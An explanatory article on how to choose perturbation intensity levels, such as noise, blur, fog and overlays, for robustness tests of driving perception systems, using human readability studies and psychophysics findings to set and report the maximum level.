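# How strong should image perturbations be? Setting human-readable intensity levels for driving perception tests

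## What perturbation intensity is and why it needs an upper limit

Perturbation testing checks how a driving system copes when its sensor data gets worse. A tester makes a controlled change to a camera image, called a perturbation, such as adding noise, blur or fog, and compares the system's responses to the original and altered images. Engineers use perturbations to imitate conditions that are hard to film, because they cannot send a car out in every combination of glare, sleet and dirty lens. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022) gives a further reason for such tests, listing poor robustness to variations in sensor input among the causes of dangerous behaviour in vehicles whose electronics have no fault.

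Every perturbation can be applied at different intensities. Thin fog changes almost nothing in an image, while thick enough fog turns it into a grey rectangle. Somewhere between the two, a failure stops being informative about the system, so someone has to decide where to set the upper limit.

### From σ to a numbered level

Gaussian noise shows the mechanics most plainly. A colour image stores three brightness values per pixel, for red, green and blue. The test program scales each value x to lie between 0 and 1, draws a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, adds it, and cuts off whatever falls outside the scale:

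$$\tilde{x} = \mathrm{clip}(x + \varepsilon,\ 0,\ 1), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

*ConwayNet* (2026), a paper on noise-resistant networks, makes a separate random draw for each value. It takes this method from ImageNet-C, a widely used benchmark of altered photographs.

Here the parameter is σ, the quantity that the program adjusts. At σ = 0.08, a mid-grey value of 0.5 lands between 0.42 and 0.58 about two times in three, and the image looks grainy. At σ = 0.38, nearly one mid-grey value in five reaches an end of the scale, and clipping erases how far past the end it would have gone. The formula sets no upper limit on σ. *ConwayNet* goes up to σ = 1.20, where the typical deviation exceeds the whole distance from black to white and about two thirds of mid-grey values end up at one end of the scale or the other.

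An intensity level, which some papers call severity, is a number, usually from 1 to 5, that stands for one setting of the parameter. *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) presents a software library for testing driver-assistance systems, and its usage example passes the noise function an image and the number 3 rather than a value of σ. One scale can then serve noise, blur and fog, whose parameters have nothing in common. But the number is close to meaningless without the list of parameter values behind it. ImageNet-C's five noise levels are σ = 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. *AVID* (2026), a benchmark of aerial images, also has five, given on the 0-to-255 scale of ordinary image files: 5, 10, 18, 28 and 40. Divided by 255, its level 5 is about 0.16, which is weaker than ImageNet-C's level 3. Labels in words need parameter values too. "Strong" noise in *The Role of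 Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) means σ = 0.5, a value chosen after preliminary trials, partly by how degraded the images looked beside the paper's other perturbations.

The levels within one list also rise unevenly. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares numbered levels with standard measures of image distortion and finds irregular gaps between levels. For some effects, the measured distortion barely rises with the level. Testers should quote the raw parameter alongside the level, because the parameter alone is a poor measure of how much harder an image has become to read. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) notes that the same increase in brightness hides objects in an already bright picture and reveals them in a dark one.

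### Unlike the training data, yet readable

An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the model's training data. Formally, the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) calls test data out-of-distribution when the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs X and correct answers Y differs from the one in training. Perturbation tests aim at a special case, covariate shift, in which P(X) changes but P(Y | X), the distribution of correct answers for a given input, does not. For example, noise changes how a picture of a pedestrian looks, but the correct answer is still "pedestrian".

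Testers depend on that second condition because they usually reuse the original image's label instead of labeling the altered image again. This is safe only while the altered image still determines the answer. With strong enough noise, a pedestrian and an empty road both turn into speckle, and the image no longer shows which label is correct.

For safety work, it also matters whether an unusual input differs from the training data or from the conditions the system was designed for. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) separates inputs that the model never learned properly from inputs outside the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions for which the maker claims safe operation. For a car built for Europe, a rare European road sign missing from most of the training images belongs to the first group,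 and a Chinese road sign belongs to the second. By the same reasoning, moderate fog that the training set lacked is a gap in the model, and a perturbation test should find it. A failure in fog heavier than the designers allowed for calls for a different response.

This doesn't carry over neatly to people because, as Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, humans have no finite training set against which an image could count as unusual. They instead measure how much less accurate people are on distorted images than on clean ones. They reanalysed recognition data for 65 conditions, each a type of distortion at one strength, in which participants sorted images into 16 categories. Accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on clean images in all but 7 conditions, and was above the one-in-16 level of guessing in 54. That leaves 47 conditions in which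 people did measurably worse than normal but still better than chance. Although the task didn't involve driving, the size of this middle group is a reason to doubt that readability ends at a sharp threshold.

Models can fail abruptly where people hardly notice a difference. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on pictures with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. They then tested it on pictures with uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount within fixed bounds. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, but the network's accuracy fell to chance. They argue that people can recognise objects in a shower of confetti even the first time they see one.

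That result is old and should not be treated as a general rule. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that training with Gaussian noise also made networks more robust to the blur, weather and digital effects in ImageNet-C. How much a perturbation differs from what a model was trained on varies between models and changes with each retraining. Human readability doesn't depend on the model or its training, which is a large part of the reason to base the limit on it.

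### Too weak and too strong

A test range that leaves out stronger perturbations can miss faults. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier checks of vision models mostly used changes that people can barely perceive. They instead applied frost, blur, colour shifts and similar effects to photographs of cars, at strengths anyone would notice. People could still see the cars easily, but ResNet-50 failed on three of the eight examples shown in the paper. A test confined to imperceptible changes would have excluded those images, so a good result on it would have been accurate but of little use. Hu and colleagues therefore require machine vision models to maintain their performance under any change that doesn't affect human judgements. They call the span of such changes the human-tolerated range.

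If the intensity range extends too far, the test produces failures on images nobody could read. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) describes a company that inspects power grids by camera and wanted to know whether its software, built on Korean images, would work in a Canadian winter. Some of the synthetic snow scenes were complete white-outs in which even experts could not have spotted a defect, so an error on them would be spurious. The paper adds that testing such images takes time away from plausible ones, so real flaws can go unnoticed even though the test looks severe.

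Testers are drawn to strong perturbations because these cause the most failures. *SwordBench* (2026), which applies ImageNet-C to the image-and-text model CLIP, reports the largest loss of accuracy at level 5 but then excludes that level because it often hides the object the model has to find. The reasoning is sound, but excluding level 5 for every effect is imprecise, since level 5 fog need not hide as much as level 5 noise.

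An image can also be an invalid test for reasons other than perturbation strength. A valid test image keeps the meaning of the original, so that the expected answer is still known, but an image can lose that meaning and still be perfectly legible. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, examined five programs that generate test images, using two automatic validity checkers and 220 human assessors. The automatic checkers accepted 84% of the images, but some of the accepted images no longer matched their labels.

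A serious objection to using human eyesight as the limit is that an image a person cannot read may still contain usable information. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a particular distortion consistently beat people on that same distortion. The human limit is therefore a policy choice rather than the point at which the task becomes impossible, and a tester should be ready to defend it as such. There are good reasons for the choice. It sets how much a tester may demand of a system that takes over a human job, and it keeps the test to images on which a person can confirm the expected answer.

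### Recorded images and moving vehicles

In a model-level test, also called an offline or open-loop test, the tester perturbs recorded images, runs the model on them, and scores its outputs against the correct answers or against its outputs on the clean images. No vehicle responds to these outputs. In a closed-loop test, the model's output steers a simulated or real vehicle, and the vehicle's new position determines the next image.

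Suppose noise makes the model steer slightly to the left. In an open-loop test, which replays a recording, the next frame still shows the road from the original driver's position, so the mistake doesn't affect later frames. In a closed-loop test, the model's steering moves the car, so the next frame shows the road from a little further left. The model may correct itself, or it may drift further, into views that weren't in its training data. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, measured in simulation how well errors on recordings predict problems in closed-loop driving, and found an even weaker correlation than earlier studies had. Engineers interviewed for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) use open-loop tests mainly for single components such as perception, and closed-loop tests to see how the components behave together.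 A perturbation intensity that causes only small errors on recordings may therefore cause larger ones when the model controls the car.

Both tests are meant to find hazards. ISO defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that arises from the behaviour of the whole vehicle, and calls a faulty result from one component an "output insufficiency". Perturbation tests usually apply a looser definition that counts collisions, lane departures and missed objects all as hazards, even though a missed object may never make the vehicle move wrongly.

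For models that label each pixel as road, vehicle, sky and so on, the usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, this is the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to the class, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. If 1,000 pixels are road, and the model marks 900 pixels as road, and 800 of those are right, the IoU is 800 / 1,100, or about 0.73. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) reports an average IoU of 0.66 for the labelling model SegFormer on clean images. Under Gaussian noise, its score ranged from 0.64 to 0.23 depending on the intensity level, so the choice of levels determines much of the result.

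Closed-loop tests need measures of how well the vehicle drives. The success rate is the share of test drives that reach the end of the route. The completion rate is how much of the route the vehicle covered before it failed or finished. Cross-track error is the vehicle's sideways distance from where it should be, which in *PerturbationDrive* is the centre of the lane. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco drove a real car along a street without lane markings and measured its distance from a region defined by three unperturbed drives.

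Steering jitter measures how unsteadily the vehicle steers. The 2025 simulator study computes it from how fast the cross-track error changes, divided by lane width, while the 2026 road study uses the average change from one steering command to the next, so their values can't be compared directly. Both studies report jitter only for drives that did not fail. At an intensity where most drives fail, the average therefore covers only the few that did not, and can make the steering look steadier than it was.

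### The order of decisions

Someone who has to set the levels faces five decisions, and each depends on the ones before it.

1. The human task. A person may still see which way the road bends long after losing sight of a cyclist on it. Until the tester has named the task, "readable" has no definite meaning.
2. The maximum, which is the strongest perturbation at which people can still do that task. Testers can find it by looking at images themselves, as the developers of PerturbationDrive did, or by running an experiment with participants.
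3. The steps below the maximum. Equal steps in σ are easy to program and need not be equal steps in difficulty.
4. The test, meaning recordings, a closed loop or both, and the order in which the levels run. Leonhard and colleagues start low and raise the intensity until the system fails. On the real car, Lambertenghi and colleagues started at level 5 and moved down only after a failure, which saves expensive driving. It also means that a pass at the top ends the matter, with levels 1 to 4 never driven, so the verdict rests entirely on where the maximum lies.
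5. The report, which has to give the task, the maximum and the parameter value behind every level. Without them a reader cannot tell a failure at σ = 0.16 from one at σ = 0.38, since both may appear in print as "level 5".

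## Deciding what a person must still be able to see

The human limit is the highest intensity at which people can still do a given visual task. To set it, the tester must choose both the task and a pass rule for how many viewers must succeed before an image counts as readable. Either choice can change the limit substantially.

### Naming, understanding and acting

Naming an object is the easiest task to score. Hu and colleagues showed people photographs and asked only whether each one contained a car. But a correct answer doesn't show that the viewer could tell where the car was or which way it was heading, since a car-shaped blur is enough to answer correctly.

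Understanding the scene is closer to what a driver does. When Lambertenghi and colleagues set the limits for their simulator study, they raised each perturbation until they could no longer understand the scene. But nobody can mark "understanding" right or wrong until someone turns it into questions, such as how many lanes there are or whether anyone is about to step off the kerb. Two careful viewers may stop at different intensities because one was thinking about the lanes and the other about the kerb.

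Choosing a safe action is closest to what the vehicle must do. It involves several tasks that depend on different visual information, such as holding a lane and braking for a cyclist. Researchers who study eyesight and driving have measured how differently the same loss of vision affects these tasks, mostly using blurring lenses.

*The Effects of Combining Reduced Luminance and Increased Blur* (Klein, 2008) describes a closed-road experiment that Higgins, Wood and Tait published in 1998. Twenty-four young drivers wore lenses that set their visual acuity, the fineness of detail they could make out, to 20/20, 20/40, 20/100 or 20/200. A person with 20/200 acuity has to stand 20 feet from a letter that someone with normal sight can read from 200 feet. As the blur increased, the drivers read fewer road signs and avoided fewer hazards, and they did not slow down enough to compensate. However, they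 did not hit more cones when manoeuvring between them.

Klein also reports a 2005 simulator study by Brooks, Tyrrell and Frank, in which people drove a winding road at 55 miles per hour through lenses of up to 10 dioptres, the unit of lens strength. Blur cut their acuity from 20/20 to 20/178, but the share of time they spent entirely inside the lane fell only from 95% to 88% at worst. A tester who set the blur limit by whether people could read signs would therefore stop early in this range, even though lane keeping would barely set a limit anywhere in it.

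Much weaker blur can also impair driving. In *Differential effects of refractive blur on day and nighttime driving performance*, Wood, Collins and colleagues (2014) had 12 young adults drive a 4 km closed circuit by day and by night, wearing lenses that added 0.5, 1 or 2 dioptres of blur. Blur and darkness worsened every driving task except lane keeping and judging gaps, and half a dioptre was enough to affect some measures. Blur impaired driving more at night, so a limit set using daylight images may allow too much blur in dark ones.

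Steering does not always tolerate image degradation better than sign reading does, so a tester cannot safely set every limit by sign reading. In Owens and Tyrrell's (1999) simulator study, *Effects of luminance, blur, and age on nighttime visual guidance*, extreme blur reduced acuity but left steering accuracy intact, while narrowing the driver's field of view disrupted steering but not acuity. By analogy, a perturbation that blacks out the edges of a camera image could spoil steering while leaving a sign in the middle legible. The tester therefore has to check the task against each type of perturbation.

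Even within hazard detection, the effect of blur depends on the object. Guidi, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2024), in *Seeing the truck, but missing the cyclist*, showed short dashcam clips to 80 licensed drivers, who reported whether they had seen a hazard, meaning a situation that called for immediate braking or swerving. The researchers adjusted the length of the clips to find how much viewing time each person needed to be right 80% of the time. The stronger of two blur settings increased that time by 176 milliseconds for pedestrians, cyclists and animals, during which a car at motorway speed travels roughly its own length. It made no significant difference for cars, trucks and buses. A blur limit based only on whether people can see a car could therefore allow images in which they are already slow to notice a cyclist.

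A tester also can't replace all these tasks with one eye-chart score, because two perturbations that leave an eye chart equally readable can affect night driving differently. *Effect of simulated visual impairment on nighttime driving performance* compares blur with simulated cataracts, with each participant having the same acuity under both. The cataracts still impaired sign recognition and hazard avoidance more than the blur did.

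These experiments can guide the choice of task but can't provide limits for camera images. Drivers steer partly by peripheral vision and by the motion of the scene past them, and a still photograph provides little of either. *Evaluation of Functional Impacts of Vision Impairment*, a review of the field, confirms the split between steering and recognition in simulators and on closed roads, but reports that the effects of optical blur on open-road driving and crash risk remain unexplored.

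Still, they give a tester good reason to match the human task to the function under test. Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a system that keeps a lane and follows other cars, as well as a model that labels every pixel, and applied the same rule to both, that a person must still be able to understand the scene. For blur, that rule may well be stricter than lane keeping requires, and it may be too loose for finding a distant pedestrian.

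### How many people have to succeed

Even once the task is fixed, people will still disagree about the intensity at which it becomes impossible. *CHAOS* (Moured, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of altered charts, applied three pass rules to the same set of human answers. A driving test can compare pass rules in the same way, but it needs its own numbers because those for charts don't transfer to roads.

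Forty-two participants looked at charts altered by effects such as blur, warping, fading and speckle, each at ten levels. For every effect they started at level 10, the strongest. A participant who judged the chart readable answered a question about it, and one who did not moved down a level and tried again. Moured and colleagues then picked three levels for each effect:

- "Easy" is the highest level at which at least 90% of participants had succeeded, counting those who had already succeeded at a stronger level.
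- "Middle" is the level with the most correct answers.
- "Hard" is the highest level at which at least one participant answered correctly.

For warping, these were levels 3, 5 and 9. The people, chart and answers were the same, and only the rule changed.

Depending on the pass rule, a tester could report that the same model lost almost none of its accuracy or more than two fifths of it. Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images, got 87.8% right on clean charts. Averaged over the ten visual effects, it scored 85.5% at the easy levels, 75.2% at the middle levels and 49.9% at the hard ones.

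The hard rule has a statistical weakness, which is that the limit tends to rise with the number of participants. Suppose that each person independently has a probability p of reading a given image correctly. The chance that at least one of n people succeeds is

$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If p is 5%, this chance is about 14% with three viewers and 88% with 42. Guessing makes matters worse. If ten viewers toss a coin to decide whether a pedestrian is present, at least one of them will be right 99.9% of the time. The rule can mark the strongest perturbation at which anyone managed to read the image, but a system that fails there has not done worse than an ordinary driver.

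The middle rule uses the peak, where people most often chose to stop and were right, so it is not a majority rule. Participants answered at the level where they stopped, so few correct answers at a weak level may only mean that most people had already answered at a stronger one. The easy rule fits most safety tests better, because a tester who reuses the original label wants nearly everyone to be able to confirm it.

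People can judge an image readable and still misread it, so their answers need to be checked. Under fading, 75% of participants got the question wrong after judging the chart readable. The question was about Botswana, whose line participants could not tell from another once green and purple had faded. Moured and colleagues note that people often underestimated how much colour information they had lost. With so few correct answers, no fading level would meet a 90% rule taken literally.

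Moured and colleagues conclude that the levels need separate definitions for each type of perturbation. That seems right, but their design can't show how much of the difference comes from the perturbations themselves, because each was tested with a different chart and question. The question used for fading depended on colour, as only 2% of the questions in the full benchmark do. The equivalent mistake with road images would be to set the fog limit using a picture of a truck and the noise limit using a picture of a child.

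A pass rule also needs a definition of success. Hu and colleagues used two. The first, accuracy, requires that people do not score significantly worse than they did on the original images. The second, consistency, requires that they keep giving the same answers as before, whether or not those are correct. If ten answers change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right, accuracy stays level but consistency falls. On a scale from 0 to 1 of how much visual information an alteration removes, the limit for contrast changes was 0.77 by accuracy and 0.28 by consistency. For frost, the limits were 0.84 by accuracy and 0.91 by consistency, so neither definition is always stricter.

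### Time, screen, motion and memory

Viewing time can change the result as much as the wording of the question. Hu and colleagues showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, to make the comparison between people and machines fair. In the first experiment by Guidi and colleagues, viewers needed an average of 298 milliseconds to detect hazards reliably in clear clips and 376 in blurred ones. Across both conditions, drivers aged 55 to 69 needed an average of 409 milliseconds, compared with 265 for those aged 20 to 35. A 200-millisecond limit would have been too short for many of these people even without blur, while unlimited time would probably have hidden the effect of blur.

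How long viewers should have depends on what the limit is for. If it is meant to confirm that the original label still holds, they should have as long as they like, because all that matters is whether the information is in the image. If it is meant to hold a system to the standard of a human driver, they should have about as long as a driver would, because delays matter on the road. In *Optical blur, fog, and glare significantly delay driver reaction time*, Asare, Anderson and colleagues gave 59 drivers video tests from the British licensing agency, with and without degraded vision. In the younger group, a 2-dioptre blur delayed reactions by an average of 0.62 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 9 metres in that time.

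Screen size, zoom and viewing distance matter because blur measured in pixels has no fixed size at the eye. Guidi and colleagues blurred their 720-pixel-high video with a disc 10.8 pixels across. They calculated that this matched the blur from a 1.7-dioptre lens for a picture 14 cm high, seen from about 40 cm. From twice as far away, the same blur would match a lens of roughly half that strength, but the picture would look smaller and small objects would be harder to make out. Noise can behave differently, because at a distance the eye blends neighbouring pixels and the grain looks finer.

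A noisy video is usually easier to read than any one of its frames, because viewers get information from several frames. At 30 frames per second, about six frames pass in 200 milliseconds. If the program draws fresh noise for each frame and the scene barely moves, a viewer who averaged six frames perfectly would reduce the noise by a factor of √6, from σ = 0.38 to about 0.16. Human vision doesn't average that precisely. Averaging also doesn't reduce blur that stays the same from frame to frame. The limit should be set using still images for a model that processes one frame at a time, and using video for a model that combines frames.

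Memory also matters, because a person who has seen the clean picture knows where the cyclist is and will go on "seeing" the cyclist for several levels after a newcomer has lost sight of it. Turning up the intensity from zero, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did, therefore risks setting the limit too high. Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by never showing anyone two versions of the same photograph. Moured and colleagues started at the strongest level, so participants never saw a clearer version before they answered, though they did see the same chart repeatedly. Asare and colleagues tested clear vision first and waited two weeks before the degraded tests, which weakens the memory of a clip but doesn't remove it.

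For an automatic braking system, a complete statement of the task and rule could read: "At least nine in ten licensed drivers who have not seen the original can tell, within one second, whether the car must brake." A tester would also state the picture size, the viewing distance, and whether the drivers saw stills or video.

### Perturbations to leave out at any intensity

If a picture of a left-hand bend is flipped horizontally, a person can still easily see which way to steer, but that direction is now the opposite of the recorded steering label. A readability limit can't exclude such perturbations, so the tester has to remove them before setting any levels.

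Lambertenghi and colleagues collected 38 types of perturbation from the literature and kept 32. They dropped rotation, which at 180 degrees turns the road upside down, and shear, which slants the picture and pushes parts of it out of the frame. They also dropped reflection, which in their catalogue joins a flipped copy of the picture to the original. They excluded these types because such changes can make it impossible even for a human to produce a valid driving command. They therefore used one human task, choosing a driving command, to select the types and another, understanding the scene, to limit the intensity.

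Rotation shows why the rule needs the word "large". A camera that has slipped two degrees in its mount is a plausible fault, and it doesn't change where the road goes. A small rotation can therefore be a fair test if the tester limits the angle to the range where the original steering command is still correct. Sideways shifts need similar care. Moving the picture to the left can look just like the car drifting to the right, which the driver should correct by steering back. The original steering label then becomes gradually more wrong as the intensity rises, even though the image stays sharp.

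For the pixel-labelling model, Lambertenghi and colleagues left out all geometric changes, including scaling and shifting, because they would have had to distort the correct labels to match, which they considered infeasible for accurate evaluation. That exclusion is more debatable because training programs routinely warp label maps together with their images. A tester with reliable code for this could keep modest geometric changes.

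They also excluded image-generating models. One kind works only on images that resemble its training data. Style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, introduced unrealistic textures and colours. A generative model may also add or remove an object, making the original label wrong for reasons unrelated to intensity.

### Tying a perturbation to a real cause

A perturbation can leave the correct answer unchanged without resembling anything that happens to a car. Hu and colleagues checked for this with CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong in computer vision. The name comes from the hazard and operability study, in which engineers go through a chemical plant part by part and ask what would happen if a quantity were higher, lower or absent. CV-HAZOP applies this method to the making of an image, from the light source through the air and the object to the camera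 and the algorithm.

To link a perturbation to the checklist, the tester identifies where in this process it acts, which property it affects there, and how it changes that property. For example, defocus blur acts at the observer, here the camera, and changes its focus. That matches entry 1018, so defocus blur counts as safety-related. If no entry fits, the tester has no documented hazard to justify the perturbation.

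Hu and colleagues cut the list from 1,470 entries to 954 by removing those about the algorithm, several observers or changes over time, because altering a single image cannot represent them. A tester working with video would want to restore the entries about time. They then examined 50 transformations from two software libraries and judged 45 to be safety-related. Of these, 31 could vary continuously in strength, and the experiment used eight, each tied to a different entry.

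This is a coarse filter, since 45 of 50 passed. It establishes that a perturbation has a plausible physical cause and a way of leading to harm, but not how strong the effect gets on real roads or whether the original label still applies.

### Is the choice arbitrary?

This method still leaves some choices arbitrary. No experiment can show that 90% is the right pass rate and 80% the wrong one. If testers can choose the task, the pass rate and the viewing time, they can set the limit almost anywhere, and a manufacturer could pick the combination that makes its system look good.

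But writing the choice down lets other people check it. In *Using the "Blur Tolerance" Technique to Predict and Optimize the Legibility Distance*, Schieber blurred pictures of highway signs and then sharpened them in steps until the observer could report the details that define the sign. Another laboratory can repeat that procedure with other observers, or object that the list of critical details is wrong. It would have little to repeat and nothing specific to dispute if the report said only "we stopped when it looked unreadable".

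Many driver licensing authorities have set the minimum acuity at 20/40. In *Even moderate visual impairments degrade drivers' ability to see pedestrians at night* (2012), 28 young adults drove a closed road at night with normal vision, with blur and with simulated cataracts, and their average acuity stayed at 20/40 or better throughout. Ophthalmology Times reported that even moderate blur and cataracts severely reduced how often, and from how far away, drivers recognised pedestrians, including drivers who had passed the licensing vision test. The standard measured the wrong task for driving at night, and researchers could show this because it specified a task and a pass mark.

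## Setting the maximum by visual inspection

The cheapest way to find the human limit is to turn up the perturbation and look at the result. A few colleagues with a screen can do this for a whole library of effects. The developers of PerturbationDrive set its levels this way:

1. Apply the perturbation to an image at low strength.
2. Raise the strength in small increments until a person can no longer read the scene.
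3. Go back one increment. This strength is the maximum, M, and becomes level 5.
4. Divide the range up to M into five uniform steps.

If the parameter starts at zero, the strength at level k is

$$s_k = \frac{k}{5}\,M$$

An error in M therefore affects every level. If the maximum is 10% too high, so is level 1.

The maximum also depends on the size of the increments. Suppose a scene becomes unreadable at a strength of 0.69. An assessor who moves in increments of 0.1 will find 0.6 readable and 0.7 unreadable, and will set the maximum at 0.6. With increments of 0.02, the maximum would be 0.68.

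Some effects leave the scene readable even at full strength. PerturbationDrive, for example, includes a greyscale filter, and most road scenes are easy to read without colour. The assessor finds no limit within the range of such an effect, so level 5 is set at full strength. A tester should mark these effects in the list of levels, because their level 5 does not show where the human limit lies.

### Two published descriptions

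For the 2025 simulator study, Lambertenghi and colleagues judged the maximum intensity themselves, stopping when they no longer understood the scene. In the 2026 paper on the software, Leonhard and colleagues describe a stricter procedure. Three assessors worked independently and stopped when a person could no longer confidently infer an appropriate driving action from the image. The assessors' agreement determined the final threshold.

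The new criterion could raise or lower the limit. On an empty road, faint road edges are enough to steer by, so an assessor might accept more fog than under the old rule. But the word "confidently" could make the assessor accept less, since a viewer can make out the road and still hesitate.

Taken literally, the new criterion might never set a maximum. A driver who can see nothing should brake, so even a completely white image implies an appropriate action. The criterion works only if the assessor must identify the action that would be right in the unperturbed image. Leonhard and colleagues presumably meant this, but a tester who adopts the criterion should state it explicitly.

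It is also unclear whether the developers calibrated the levels twice. In a September 2025 draft of the software paper, Leonhard and colleagues mention only "a human observer" and do not specify a driving action or the number of assessors. The draft and the 2026 paper both give the code version as 1.0.0, so the later text may describe the same calibration more fully. Users of the library should report the parameter values from the installed code.

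### Moving overlays follow a different rule

PerturbationDrive can also add moving effects such as rain, smoke, birds or glare. The program takes a video clip filmed against a green screen, makes the green transparent, and lays what remains over the camera image. Its intensity parameter is the opacity α. In the usual blending formula, each covered pixel becomes

$$\text{result} = \alpha \cdot \text{overlay} + (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{original}$$

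Leonhard and colleagues set the lowest level at α = 0.20 and the highest at α = 1.0, where the overlay is fully visible. With uniform steps, this rule gives levels of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 without taking readability into account.

The effect of full opacity depends on how much of the picture the clip covers. A few birds at α = 1.0 hide very little, whereas dense smoke could hide the whole road. Level 5 could therefore be well below the human limit for one clip and far above it for another. Users can also add their own clips, which get the same opacity scale without anyone checking them.

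The position of the raindrops also matters. In one variant, the program starts them in the parts of the image on which the model relies most, such as lane markings or other vehicles. A person may need to see those parts too, so drops there can do more damage than drops of the same opacity in the sky. A tester who wants overlay levels to mean the same as the levels of other perturbations has to inspect each clip as moving video and set a separate maximum for it.

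### Looking from the clear end

In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, turning up a stimulus until the observer's answer changes is an old technique called the method of limits. In its classical form, the experimenter raises the stimulus in some series and lowers it in others, then averages the points at which the answer changed.

Both directions are needed because observers make two kinds of error. An observer who has repeatedly answered "yes, I can see it" may keep saying so out of habit after the stimulus has become invisible. Another may expect the change and say "no" too early. The PerturbationDrive procedure, as described, runs only from readable to unreadable, so it cannot be used to estimate how large these errors are.

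With pictures, the assessor's memory of the clear image adds to these errors. Wu, Shimojo and colleagues (2012), in *Shared Visual Attention Reduces Hindsight Bias*, measured its effect in a task very close to an assessor's job. They asked 97 students to judge whether each of a set of blurred photographs contained a person. Other students, in groups of 20, then saw the same blurred photographs and estimated how many of the 97 had answered yes, earning more money for accurate estimates.

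One group saw each photograph in its clear form first. After Wu and colleagues allowed for how many of the 97 had said yes, this group's estimates were 35 percentage points higher for photographs with people than for those without. The gap was 18 points in a group that had only read whether a person was present, and 8 points in a group with no advance information. An assessor who starts from the clear image is likely to overestimate other people's success in the same way.

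Asking assessors to ignore what they know is unlikely to help. Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people told about this bias and asked to avoid it were just as biased. Wu and colleagues reduced the bias by showing the estimators where the first group had looked, but that requires an eye tracker. It is simpler to use assessors who have never seen the clear image.

*Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005) reports some contrary evidence. Participants saw line drawings that became either steadily worse or steadily clearer. Young children claimed to see an object at stronger degradation when they had started from the clear drawing, but the 12 adults did not. Several adults said they had tried to answer as if they did not know what the object was. So a careful assessor may be able to compensate for having seen the clear image,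 at least with a drawing of one familiar object. I put more weight on the study by Wu and colleagues, because finding a person somewhere in a photograph is much closer to reading a road scene.

### Looking from the unreadable end

Starting with the strongest perturbation avoids this problem but creates another. Bruner and Potter (1964) projected eight colour slides out of focus and slowly sharpened them. *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes three starting levels of blur and sharpening times of 13, 35 or 122 seconds. The sharpening always stopped short of full focus, at a set point for each picture, and viewers then reported what they saw. The more blurred the picture had been at the start, the less likely they were to recognise it at the end.

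In a second experiment, some viewers watched pictures go from extreme to moderate blur, and others watched the reverse. Bernstein and colleagues report that those who watched the pictures sharpen did far worse. Bruner and Potter attributed this to people forming a wrong guess early and holding on to it.

Rohrlich and colleagues think viewers group the parts of the picture wrongly, which is a more basic mistake than a wrong guess. They cite an earlier study in which people shown a blurred photograph of a black puppy on grass took the shadow beneath it for part of its body. Their guesses included a bull and a grand piano. Similarly, an assessor who mistakes a dark verge for the road may keep doing so as the fog thins.

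The limit will therefore tend to be too high when assessors start from the clear image and too low when they start from the unreadable one. There is little reason to expect these errors to be equal, so averaging the two limits may not correct them. In the experiments by Rohrlich and colleagues, starting from a worse picture significantly delayed recognition of blurred drawings but not of drawings with missing pieces. A 100-millisecond first view of a blurred drawing was enough to cause a delay, and the effect could last at least 105 seconds, so a short break between images won't remove it.

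The bias can also depend on what the picture shows. *The role of perceptual difficulty in visual hindsight bias for emotional faces* (Burgess and Lien, 2022) cites a study that found it for emotional faces other than happy ones. So a tester can't measure the bias once and subtract the same amount for every image.

### One image standing for many

A maximum found on one image may be wrong for the next. Rohrlich and colleagues had this problem when they prepared drawings at five levels of blur, aiming for 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of people to recognise them. They tested 42 drawings on 40 volunteers and kept the 30 that came closest to the 10% and 90% targets. Even then, they had to set the blur separately for each drawing.

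These were plain line drawings, mostly of single objects, and road scenes vary far more. A lorry 20 metres ahead stays visible in fog that hides a pedestrian at 60 metres. The choice of scene matters even more under the driving-action rule, because "carry on" is a safe guess on a straight, empty road long after the details are no longer visible.

A driving test needs one fog setting for the whole dataset, so the tester can't adjust the fog for each image the way Rohrlich and colleagues adjusted their blur. If the tester finds the maximum on an easy scene, some level 5 images will be unreadable. The tester should therefore base the maximum on the harder scenes that the system is meant to handle.

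The levels may also be used with a different camera. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied PerturbationDrive's levels to rendered street scenes and to two driving simulators, whose images measured 240 by 320 pixels. For the later road study, they reused the library's five-level configuration with a camera whose images were 800 pixels wide. If a blur has a fixed width in pixels, it covers 2.5 times as large a share of a 320-pixel-wide image as of an 800-pixel-wide one, so the same level would be much milder on the car.

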